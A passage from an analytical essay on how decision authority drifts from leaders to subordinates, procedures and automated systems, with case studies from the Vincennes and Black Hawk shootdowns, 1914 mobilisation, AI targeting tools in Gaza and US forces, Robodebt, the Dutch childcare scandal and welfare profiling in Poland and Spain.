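His superior's approval added little protection. According to the investigators, the superior took into account that the Vincennes had identified the plane as an F-14 and reported it inbound, and that he had told the ship to warn it. Both reports about the plane came from the ship asking for permission. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the superior had formal authority, but the crew had most of the real authority through its reading of the data.

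The commander of the USS Sides, 18 miles away, also had the plane on his radar, but he judged that it was no threat and turned to something else. He had noticed that it was giving off no radar signals and was at 11,000 feet. This suggests that a different captain might have held fire, but the comparison is imperfect because the plane was not flying towards the Sides and the ship was not in a gun battle.

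The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the altitude report mattered. General George Crist, who headed the regional command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any one piece of information would have settled the matter in so little time. Rogers's computer system was correct, but the people interpreting it made mistakes, and the investigators concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the system.

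All the reviewers found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew, and the investigators found that he had followed the rules of engagement. Outsiders can't check the second finding, because the Pentagon deleted the text of the rules from the published report. Both groups judged the decision to fire mainly on the information in the ship's control room, but a broader view would include how common airliners were. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one control centre in the region in a single week that July. If one in a thousand strayed from the middle of its corridor and missed the warnings, nearly two a week would have looked suspicious, while the last confirmed Iranian air attack on a ship had been in February.

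The working test for drift gives a mixed result. A crew with different expectations might well have let the plane pass. But the government had knowingly given captains the right to fire first when they saw hostile intent, and it had sent the ships knowing the risks. It had not agreed to the shooting down of an airliner, an error that a check of the altitude might have caught. Shooting down airliners did not become American policy, and the ships in the Gulf continued the mission that the government had given them.

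The shot did commit the government to defending it. In his first public account, Crowe said the plane was flying fast, outside its normal corridor, and diving towards the ship. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that the investigation contradicted him on each point. In his review of the investigation, Crowe still held Iran mainly responsible. In 1992 he acknowledged on television that the Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters when it fired. It had entered them while pursuing the gunboats. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

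### Practical drift over northern Iraq

Another American inquiry dealt with a much slower change. After the 1991 Gulf War, a US-led coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of northern Iraq to protect the Kurds. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters there, killing all 26 people on board. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a report by the GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, reviewed the military's inquiries into the shootdown. Snook notes in *Friendly Fire* that almost two years of investigation found no single culprit.

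A radar plane controlled both flights, and several safeguards should have kept them apart. Written procedure required fighters to sweep the zone before anyone else entered, but helicopters often went in first. The Black Hawks used the identification code meant for flights outside the zone, and their radios were on a different frequency from the fighters'. The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that the day's flight orders gave no details of the helicopters' trip, so the controller did not tell the F-15 pilots about it. The pilots flew past to identify the Black Hawks and mistook them for Russian-built Hinds, which Iraq flew.

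Snook, an army officer who had survived friendly fire, calls the underlying process "practical drift", the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. Headquarters writes rules for the worst case, when every unit depends on all the others. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and some rules only get in the way. Each unit finds a shortcut that works, and newcomers learn it. But each unit still assumes that the others follow the written rules, and that assumption fails when they suddenly depend on one another.

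Suppose four independent safeguards each fail in 5% of unexpected meetings between two friendly flights. All four fail together once in 160,000 meetings. If local habits have disabled three of them, the fourth still fails once in 20 meetings, leaving the flights unprotected. In the other 19, it works, and everyone takes the result as proof that the system is safe. If such meetings are rare, the problem can go unnoticed for years.

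Practical drift, a change in behaviour, can cause drift of authority, a change in who controls a decision. A written procedure reflects the command's decision about how much risk to accept, so when squadrons stopped following it, they began setting that risk themselves. Units with different habits would have left the helicopters better protected, so the first half of the working test is probably met. The second half depends on what headquarters knew. Officers who noticed one exception and let it stand accepted that exception but not the combined danger of all of them, just as the pump maker's head of purchasing signed each order without deciding to use a single supplier.

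This makes the Black Hawk case a better example of drift than the Vincennes. But it is only one accident, and Snook explained it after the fact. Practice departs from procedure in most large organisations, usually without disaster, and sometimes because the people doing the work have found a better way. An inquiry that starts from an accident can't show how often those departures were improvements.

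### Did timetables take the choice from governments in 1914?

A. J. P. Taylor's *War by Timetable* (1969) argues that the First World War was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables". Each army planned to get its men to the frontier before the enemy did, so when one country mobilised in 1914, its neighbours felt they had to follow. Staff officers had worked out the schedules for moving millions of men by rail years ahead, and nobody could improvise new ones in a week. Germany's schedule began with an attack on France through Belgium, even if the quarrel was with Russia. On Taylor's account, the leaders started a war when they thought they were only making threats.

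The Russian decision shows what Taylor had in mind. Russia wanted to support Serbia against Austria-Hungary, and calling up only the troops facing Austria might have alarmed Germany less. Senior officers advised that a partial call-up would wreck the plan for general mobilisation, leaving Russia unable to defend its frontier in Poland if Germany joined in. The tsar's choice resembles the take-it-or-leave-it offers in Romer and Rosenthal's model. He could refuse general mobilisation, but his officers had told him that refusal would leave the country exposed.

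Yet Nicholas II did refuse, at least for a day. He approved general mobilisation on 29 July and cancelled it that evening. On 30 July he resisted again, saying that he did not want to be responsible for sending so many men to their deaths, until his foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded him. Sazonov then telephoned the chief of staff and told him he could smash his telephone, so that the tsar could not cancel the order again. Nobody would have needed that precaution if the timetable had already made mobilisation impossible to stop. The tsar understood what he was ordering, and the people around him knew that he could still stop it.

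Marc Trachtenberg's rebuttal centres on this point. In his early-1990s article "The Meaning of Mobilization in 1914", he argued that political leaders knew general mobilisation would very probably mean war and chose it with that in mind. In a later essay in Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), *New Light on 1914?*, he gives two further reasons to doubt that the military machinery overwhelmed diplomacy. First, the continental governments gave very little thought to what a settlement might contain, so there was little diplomacy to overwhelm. Second, it was the danger of war that might have made them compromise, so moving towards war was part of how they bargained.

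Dale Copeland, replying in the same forum, disagrees with Trachtenberg about German responsibility. He thinks Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement it could get, because it expected Russia to grow stronger. But he gives the timetables even less importance, since the exact order of the mobilisations hardly matters if Germany wanted the war.

Other historians doubt that the plans were as rigid as Taylor supposed. Ham compares the first train to the nuclear button in *War by train timetable*, but accepts that stopping the trains would have been difficult rather than technically impossible. Hamilton and Herwig's *War Planning* describes a murky process of continual revision, with last-minute reversals by anxious and poorly informed people. Herwig writes in *The Marne, 1914* that no government mentioned an unstoppable timetable, even in passing, when it decided for war.

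Herwig also notes that no government had formally adopted a war plan, by which he means that the plans did not cause the war. But it also means that staff officers had spent years deciding which options their governments would have in a crisis, without settling those choices with political leaders. If Russia's planners had prepared a workable partial mobilisation, the tsar would have had a third option in July 1914. We can't know whether he would have taken it or whether it would have kept the peace.

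The decision for war therefore fails the second half of the working test, because the people entitled to make it did so knowingly. There is stronger evidence of drift in the list of options, which general staffs had narrowed long before anyone needed it. This narrowing would have been hard to notice in peacetime, when a missing plan made no difference.

### Programs that propose targets

Some armed forces now use AI to list possible targets. A program combines sources such as phone data, surveillance images and intelligence files, then proposes buildings to bomb or people to treat as enemy fighters. Officers decide whether to strike, so the program is a delegate with no formal authority to use force, like the purchasing assistant who only writes the shortlist.

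Israel had such a system before the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Its former chief of staff, Aviv Kochavi, said that year that the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting in 2021. In November 2023 the military said it used a system called Habsora, or "the Gospel", to produce targets quickly. By its own figures, it attacked about 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war, or roughly 430 a day. In the 51-day war of 2014 it had attacked between 5,000 and 6,000, or a little over 100 a day. AI alone can't explain the rise, since Israel's war aims were also far larger than in 2014.

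The more serious claims concern a system for identifying people. *‘Lavender’* (Yuval Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of the system's lists after a check of several hundred names found it was right about 90% of the time. Some officers then spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

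One person spending 20 seconds on each name could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, compared with three years at ten minutes each. If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake, and a 20-second check of their sex would have removed very few of them. The officers also said that the number of names depended on the score the army required to count a person as a militant. Whoever changed that threshold was making a choice about thousands of people at once.

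Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (2024), a broader New York Times investigation by Patrick Kingsley, Natan Odenheimer and colleagues, later reported similar limits, based on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. An order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. In earlier wars in Gaza, the limit was often zero and rarely reached ten.

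The Israeli military denies much of this. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers must assess the expected harm to civilians from each strike. It told the Times that its rules had changed after 7 October but that its forces had followed the law.

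### What unnamed sources can show

Some facts reach the public only because reporters can protect officers who would be punished for speaking. When several people who did the same work describe the same procedure, and a second newsroom finds documents that fit, it is reasonable to believe the procedure existed. This is why the civilian limits are better supported than the review times. The military also confirmed that its rules had changed, but it did not confirm the numbers.

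Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a practice was. Six officers can describe what they and their colleagues did, but not the average time an entire army spent on a target. Readers can't judge whether a source was senior enough to know why a rule changed, or had a reason to blame the system or a superior. The Guardian published the six officers' accounts at the same time as Abraham, but its article relied on the same interviews, so it does not independently confirm them.

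Honest witnesses can also be wrong about numbers. Several people on the Vincennes remembered the airliner at about 7,800 feet, and one said he couldn't get the figure out of his mind. Investigators could correct them because the ship had recorded each altitude and each press of a button, and the recordings showed the airliner above 12,000 feet. The equivalent for Gaza would be records of when an officer opened a file, what the system showed and when he approved the strike. Israel has not published such records. An official denial without them deserves the same caution as an unnamed officer's estimate.

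### Did leaders set the pace?

On the published evidence, leaders chose the thresholds. The Times traced the limit of 20 civilians to an order that the military leadership issued within hours of the Hamas attack. From November 2023, it reported, the military halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger when striking low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat, so commanders could still change the limits weeks after setting them. If these reports are right, leaders explicitly gave junior officers more power, and the higher limits would not count as drift under the working test.

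According to the reports, an order on 8 October 2023 also limited the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger to 500 a day, and the leadership removed that limit two days later. Under the daily limit, officers could approve 25 strikes a day that each endangered 20 civilians, the maximum per strike. Without it, 100 such strikes could endanger 2,000 civilians in a day while each stayed within the rules. Some military officials told the Times that the daily limit had been meant to restrain the number of strikes. Removing it left a limit on each strike but none on the total. The leaders made that choice, but it is unclear from the reports whether they had worked out its possible consequences.

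The pace is harder to judge. Abraham's sources described superiors shouting for more targets, which suggests that commanders wanted speed and used the system to get it. But Israel's air force had run short of targets in earlier wars, and a program that never runs out of them removes that limit. If analysts could have found only a few targets a day, leaders might have planned a narrower campaign, or they might have ordered the same bombing with less information about what they were hitting. Minutes of the decisions could help settle this, but they remain secret.

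The strongest case for drift concerns who counted as a militant. Training the program on different examples would have changed whom it marked, and officers who checked little more than a target's sex could not have corrected for that. The army knowingly approved the system and apparently knew its approximate error rate, but it is less clear that anyone with the authority to define the enemy had examined which kinds of people the system tended to misidentify. Abraham's sources said that it sometimes marked police officers, relatives of militants and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. In experiments, people often defer to an adviser even when they have time to think, so a check lasting seconds would be a poor safeguard against this kind of bias.

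### American use and American policy

Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI had helped to find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. The programs, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven, picked out possible targets in images for people to check. Moore said that a person reviewed every step that used AI. Central Command had also tried a program that recommended which weapon to use and in what order to attack, but it often did worse than people. On this account, the command tested giving AI more authority and held back because of the results.

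Training exercises show the pressure to go faster. Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University, describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven system. About 20 people did targeting work comparable to that of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps aimed to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to strike or dismiss. Divided among 20 people, that leaves 72 seconds for each decision. The corps chose this goal openly, so it isn't an example of drift. But a commander who adopts it also limits how closely anyone can examine each target, even if she doesn't realize it.

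US policy on autonomous weapons is in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last rewrote in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review some kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive is about weapons, so a program that only recommends targets to an officer falls largely outside it. The policy therefore regulates weapons that fire by themselves more closely than the systems most likely to influence a long series of human decisions.

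Burak Oktenli, in a 2026 commentary for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that the directive sets a requirement but provides no mechanism for meeting it. If a system acts unless someone stops it, and finishes before anyone can, the commander is responsible for a decision she never made. He proposes a check outside the AI model, where an enemy who deceives the model can't reach it. The system would pause before an action with serious consequences and abort if no authorisation arrived in time. Low-stakes steps, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead without a person's approval.

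This would reverse command by negation, under which subordinates on the Vincennes could carry on unless a superior objected. It would not have saved the airliner, because Rogers authorised the shot himself. Oktenli also warns that harmless steps can add up to serious harm, but his pause would check only one strike at a time. A commander who wanted to control the total would also need a limit on it, such as the daily limit that Israel reportedly dropped after two days, and someone to count the strikes.

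## Inquiries into government agencies and automated decisions

Civilian agencies usually leave fuller records than armies at war. A benefits office keeps its legal advice and its briefs to ministers, and an inquiry can make officials explain those papers under oath. The records matter because legislatures delegate so much. A parliament can't assess a million benefit claims itself, and few of its members know enough chemistry to set a safe limit for a pollutant. Legislators may also leave a law vague because they can't agree on the details, or because they would rather an agency took the blame.

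### How far an agency can move a policy

Political scientists call it bureaucratic drift when an agency moves policy away from what the legislature enacted. The legislature can reverse the move with a new law, but only if everyone who must approve the law prefers the change. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed a theory of political control around this problem, beginning with their 1987 article "Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control".

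Suppose a scale from 0 to 100 measures how strictly an agency limits pollution. The two chambers of the legislature compromise on a law that sets the limit at 50, but the agency's staff want 70:

House 40 · enacted law 50 · Senate 60 · agency 70

If the staff enforce the law at 70, both chambers would prefer 60, so they can agree on a new law. If the staff enforce it at 60, the House objects, but the Senate has exactly the policy it wanted and blocks any change, so nobody can reverse the agency's ten-point shift.

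Any policy between 40 and 60 is safe from reversal in this example, so the agency's freedom depends on how far the chambers disagree. If they wanted 48 and 52, the staff could move the policy only two points from 50. If new laws also needed the signature of a president who wanted 65, the staff could move it as far as 65, unless the chambers had the votes to override a veto. Romer and Rosenthal's official gained power from a fallback that the law fixed, whereas this agency creates its own fallback by acting first.

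Unlike the pump maker's head of purchasing, the House in this example sees what is happening, but it can't act. The Senate knowingly accepts the new policy, even though it had no right to choose that policy alone.

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast argued that legislatures rely on procedures set in advance because reversal is so difficult. An agency may have to announce a proposed rule, invite comments, explain its decision with evidence and defend it in court. These steps slow the agency down and alert the people affected, who can complain to politicians before the policy is settled. Legislators can also "stack the deck", for example by giving one group the right to sue or by putting the burden of proof on another. The agency then keeps hearing from the people the law was meant to help, even after the legislators who passed it have left office.

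The evidence for deck-stacking is mixed. Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays to doctors. After inviting comments, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency by other means.

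### From the front desk to the program

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky argued that police officers, welfare workers and other front-line officials make policy through the routines and shortcuts they use to handle individual cases. He wrote that policy is in important ways "made in the crowded offices and daily encounters of street-level workers". Chang and Brewer (2022) write, in terms close to Aghion and Tirole's, that higher officials may have more formal authority, but front-line ones are more likely to affect citizens' lives.

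*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how officials in the Dutch student grants office made decisions. They once gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. When the head of the department saw a student arrive by car, he decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education.

Computers arrived in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, which left the officials less discretion. By the early 1980s they could do little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. A person assessed an application only if the student objected.

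Someone still had to decide what a vague term in the law meant, and Bovens and Zouridis argue that this discretion passed to system designers, legal staff and computer experts. A designer's reading of a term applies to every student in the country, whereas 200 officials might each have read it differently. In the grants system, the designers turned the rules on travel expenses into a formula, and an administrative court later rejected their reading of the law.

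Students also benefited, because a program's decision doesn't depend on whether an official saw them arrive by car. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which expert systems greatly improved the legal quality of decisions. A single court ruling can also correct a program for everyone, whereas 200 officials might each continue as before. But someone must first notice the designer's choice and challenge it.

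### Robodebt and the number 26

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. It raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the small rule behind it. A computer took a person's yearly pay from tax records, divided it evenly among the fortnights of the year, and compared the average with the income they had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher and the person couldn't show that they had not under-reported, the government demanded money back.

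Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. She truthfully reports no income while on the benefit. The computer spreads her yearly pay of $26,000 evenly over 26 fortnights, so it records $1,000 of unreported income for each fortnight she was on the benefit. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, she receives a demand for $450 for each of 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owes nothing. The real scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year, so people could need payslips several years old.

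Two departments were involved. Human Services ran the payments and designed the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for the policy. Officials in both raised objections before it began, as the legal magazine LSJ and The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* recount:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | An official in Human Services objects that nobody has tested the plan with lawyers or outsiders. Lawyers in Social Services advise that averaging does not accord with the law, which assesses income by the fortnight. |
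| January 2015 | Human Services sends its minister, Marise Payne, a brief that identifies a possible need for new legislation. |
| 20 February 2015 | The social services minister, Scott Morrison, authorises further work on the proposal. |
| 25 March 2015 | The Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approves it. The proposal before the committee mentions neither averaging nor the legal problem. |
| January 2017 | After public criticism, Human Services pauses the scheme to make changes. |
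| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds that the scheme complies with the law. It resumes. |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging do not comply with the law. |
| 2020 | The government settles a class action and cancels the debts. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologises. |

Five years passed between the first legal advice and the end of the scheme. During that time, many of the checks that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast describe were in place. People complained, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that a tribunal rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling applied only to one person's debt, so the department kept using averaging in other cases. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme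 (2023) made 57 recommendations, including that significant tribunal decisions be brought to senior officials' attention through a formal system and that decisions with wider implications be published.

### Who decided on Robodebt?

People chose to calculate the debts by dividing by 26, and some of them knew of the advice against it. The scheme's nickname wrongly attributes their decision to a robot. The computer added no bias of its own, since any program that did the same division would have produced the same debts.

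The Royal Commission held senior people responsible. In findings that North Coast Voices reproduces, it rejected Morrison's evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was an established practice. It found that he knew averaging was the basis of the new approach and that Social Services had advised that it needed legislation. The later proposal to Cabinet reversed that legal position without explanation. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

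The commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. The anti-corruption commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager in Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official in Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It concluded that there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence by either of them. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

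The Cabinet committee lost real authority over the policy. If the proposal had disclosed the averaging and the legal advice, the committee might have refused it or asked for legislation first, so the people who drafted it had influence that nobody had knowingly given them. The proposal was one of 51 from the social services portfolio in that budget, and a committee considering so many depends heavily on the information in each one. But the loss of authority came from a critical omission in a single document, after officials had raised the problem in writing, and not from a long series of defensible choices.

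Robodebt is therefore a poor example of drift, but it shows why claims of drift need checking. An official who says that the policy "emerged" from the system may be describing a pattern that nobody saw, or may be concealing a choice that someone made. An inquiry can tell which only if it looks for people who knew. Blaming individuals can also leave part of the failure unexplained, because punishing two officials would not explain why so many other people let the scheme run for over four years. Self-Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* includes the commissioner's remark on how little interest anyone had shown in whether the scheme was legal.

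Several of the recommendations would make that kind of silence harder. A budget proposal would have to include any legal advice on whether it needs new legislation, and outside experts would be able to examine the rules in automated systems. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process and dealing with the Ombudsman.

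### The Dutch "all or nothing" rule

In the Netherlands, the damage came from an "all or nothing" reading of the law on childcare allowances. Working parents received an allowance and paid part of the cost of childcare themselves. If they could not account for all of their own share, the tax office could reclaim the entire year's allowance. Suppose a family received €12,000 and could not prove that it had paid the last €300 of its share. It could have to repay the full €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule might have cost it a few hundred euros. DutchNews (2023) reports that the authorities wrongly treated thousands of families as fraudsters over minor errors, such as sending documents late.

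No single person approved this rule the way a committee approved Robodebt. Parliament passed a strict law, the tax office read it strictly, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years. Politicians were also demanding a tougher approach after a fraud involving Bulgarian claimants. The parliamentary committee cited in DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) found that the court kept approving "all or nothing" even after the disastrous consequences were known.

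In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its position and held that the tax office could take proportionality into account, although Parliament had not changed the law in the meantime. The reversal is unusually good evidence on the first half of the working test, because the same statute allowed two very different policies. Officials and judges with other leanings could have chosen the milder one years earlier.

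The answer to the second half of the test changes over time. Members of parliament who voted for the law had not agreed to ruin families over paperwork, so the early years look like drift. Later, people with the power to question the policy learned what was happening, and it continued because they let it. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of more than 200 families and recommended compensation. The same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax office, advised that it had acted wrongly and should pay, but her superiors did not follow her advice. The first parliamentary inquiry, which published *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), also singled out Eric Wiebes, the junior finance minister once responsible for benefits. It found that he knew the anti-fraud methods had disproportionate consequences for parents (DutchNews, 2020).

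The tax office used a risk-scoring program to pick applications for officials to check, and it admitted giving 11,000 people extra scrutiny because they had dual nationality. Selection of this kind affected who came under suspicion, and accounts of the scandal often blame an algorithm. However, "all or nothing" determined how much a family lost, and it would have been just as harsh if officials had picked the files by hand.

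The second inquiry blamed all three branches of government. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) quotes the inquiry's conclusion that most of parliament had failed in its "legislative and supervisory task". Each court ruling for the tax office gave its officials another reason to think their reading of the law was correct, although courts are supposed to stop an agency that has gone too far.

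Correction was slow and reportedly produced an error of its own. The scandal became public in 2018, the cabinet resigned over it in January 2021, and in February 2024 some parents were still waiting for effective compensation. DutchNews' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024) reported that one couple was still trying to get their children back from foster care. The government paid €30,000 or more to each person it accepted as a victim. It had expected to pay several thousand people and paid 44,000 people. NL Times (2026) reported in June that, according to a newspaper's unnamed sources, at least 20,000 of these people were not victims, and senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings. At €30,000 each, those payments would come to at least €600 million. A standard payment spared parents another long demand for documents, but the government was again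 applying a simple rule to thousands of different cases.

### Officials who could reject the score

Robodebt's recipients and the Dutch parents had little of the protection an official can provide by reviewing the whole case before a demand goes out. Some governments keep an official in that role and record how often he or she disagrees with the computer.

From 2014, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles. Staff entered answers to a set of questions, the program added up a score, and the profile determined which kinds of help a person could apply for. About a third of people were put in the third profile and could apply for almost no help. Counsellors could change the result, but *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska) reports that counsellors did so in only 0.58% of cases. Nearly half the counsellors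 (49.3%) had changed a result at least once.

To change a profile, a counsellor had to write a justification, and the software displayed a warning that the system recorded every change. Counsellors also had little time. There was one for every 234 unemployed people in 2014, and in 2015 most interviews lasted no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds for each of the 16 questions counsellors had to fill in.

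In Poland, staff rarely overrode the computer's profiles of unemployed people, but they exercised a good deal of judgement that the override rate did not capture. The unemployed person could not see the list of possible answers to the profiling questions, so the counsellor decided which one fitted. The listed obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor recorded it as "too much competition" or as a lack of job-seeking skills, depending on what she thought would put employers off. Some staff also adjusted profiles to suit the person's expectations. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) nevertheless found that for many clerks the computer was the definitive decision-maker.

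Officials made the most important choices even earlier. Internal ministry documents show that they tuned the scoring to put about 60% of people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the targets to 70% and 15%. They finished much of this work before parliament passed the law. As Bovens and Zouridis predicted, discretion had moved to the design stage, but ministry officials exercised most of it themselves and gave the statistician a narrow task. The program let the ministry ration help without a public debate about who should not receive it.

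In an official evaluation, 44% of job-centre staff called the system useless for their daily work, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). A digital-rights group campaigned against it, and Poland's human rights commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled against the profiling rules in 2018. The government stopped using the program in 2019, and overrides by counsellors played little part in bringing it to an end.

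Spain's VioGén system has lasted much longer. Since 2007 it has estimated the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer further violence. Police enter her answers, and the resulting score determines how closely they protect her. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases, although they could raise it. Officials gave The New York Times the same figure a decade later, for a report that The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

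According to the AI Incident Database, an outside audit by the Eticas foundation found that officers raised the score less often when they felt overworked. Aghion and Tirole's model of overload would predict this. The interior ministry, which had refused Eticas access to its data, told elDiario.es that the audit rested on 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk assessments.

Unlike the Polish job centres, the Spanish police can compare a score with what happened afterwards. About 8% of women with a negligible score and 14% with a low one later reported further harm, so the scores are somewhat predictive. A judicial review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had received one of these two scores. That is a terrible number, but a system can rank risk fairly well and still leave more than half of the deaths among people it ranks as low-risk. If 90% of all women who report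 violence received these two scores, for example, the other 10% would account for 43 of the 98 deaths, and their risk would be about seven times as high.

Spain kept the system and introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in 2025. The ministry had knowingly chosen to base protection on a score, so officers' deference to the score is not in itself drift. It is less clear whether anyone with the authority to decide had considered how many women the thresholds would leave without close protection.

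European data protection law limits decisions "based solely on automated processing" when they have serious effects on people. Having a person approve every result does not necessarily take a system outside that rule. Regulators have warned that organisations cannot avoid it "by fabricating human involvement", as *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) notes. The consultation asked for views because nobody had yet fully defined what makes a person's involvement meaningful.

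### AI that reviews claims and drafts rules

Newer government projects use AI for work that requires more interpretation than dividing by 26. In January 2026 Medicare began a trial in six US states in which private companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments meet its rules before it pays for them. The agency that runs Medicare requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to refuse, but it also pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a reason to favour refusal in close cases. As with the Polish counsellor, the value of the clinician's check depends largely on how many cases she handles and how easily she can disagree with the AI.

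Federal agencies have also brought AI into rulemaking. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, had built an AI tool to find federal regulations that the law no longer required. DOGE planned to review about 200,000 regulations and eliminate half of them. At the housing department, the tool had reportedly produced decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation in under two weeks. A housing official told the newspaper that the tool had misread the law in several places. The White House said it had not approved any single plan. In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the transportation department planned to draft new regulations with Google's Gemini.

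Whether a law "requires" a regulation is often open to interpretation, as the Council of State's change of mind showed. A tool that leaned slightly towards "not required" could lead agencies to repeal thousands of rules, each on a defensible reading. No published evidence shows that this has happened. Federal agencies must normally let the public comment before they repeal a rule, which gives outsiders a chance to catch a bad reading. That protection could weaken if agencies used the same AI model to sort the comments, because its lean would also affect which objections officials read. It could also weaken because of an April 2025 presidential memorandum, which told agencies to repeal regulations they considered plainly unlawful without inviting comments, wherever the law allows.

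## Tests that could detect the drift

In the 1970s the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer law, sued the country's largest oil and cereal companies, investigated undertakers and used-car dealers, and tried to restrict advertising to children. By 1979 many people thought Congress had lost control of the agency. Critics who believed US agencies in general had escaped control pointed out that Congress rarely held hearings on the agencies' work and that its members often knew little about it.

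Weingast and Moran, in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), replied that these facts fit the opposite theory just as well. If an agency knows that a committee can cut its budget, influence who runs it and call its leaders to a hostile hearing, it will do what the committee wants without being told. They called hearings a "club behind the door", and committees have to carry out such a threat less often when it works well.

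A low override rate is just as ambiguous, since a delegate may simply avoid proposing anything his principal would refuse.

To decide between the two theories, Weingast and Moran (1983), in *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?*, compared the FTC's work with its overseers' wishes, which they measured by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave senators. From 1964 to 1976, when the Senate subcommittee that oversaw the FTC had higher scores, the agency brought a larger share of its cases under a new consumer credit law and a smaller share under an old law protecting small businesses. Almost all of the subcommittee's members changed after the 1976 election. Its average score fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from 46 to 38. The new members punished the FTC for still pursuing investigations that the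 former members had wanted.

The study is not conclusive, because a swing in public opinion could have influenced both the senators and the agency. It also found control by one subcommittee, which may not have represented Congress as a whole. But a firm can use the same method when a new manager arrives. If she cares more about delivery times than her predecessor did and the mix of orders doesn't change, the assistant probably isn't following her wishes. Managers don't change often, and other things usually change with them, so a firm that wants better evidence has to create it.

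### Setting the delegate's lean by coin flip

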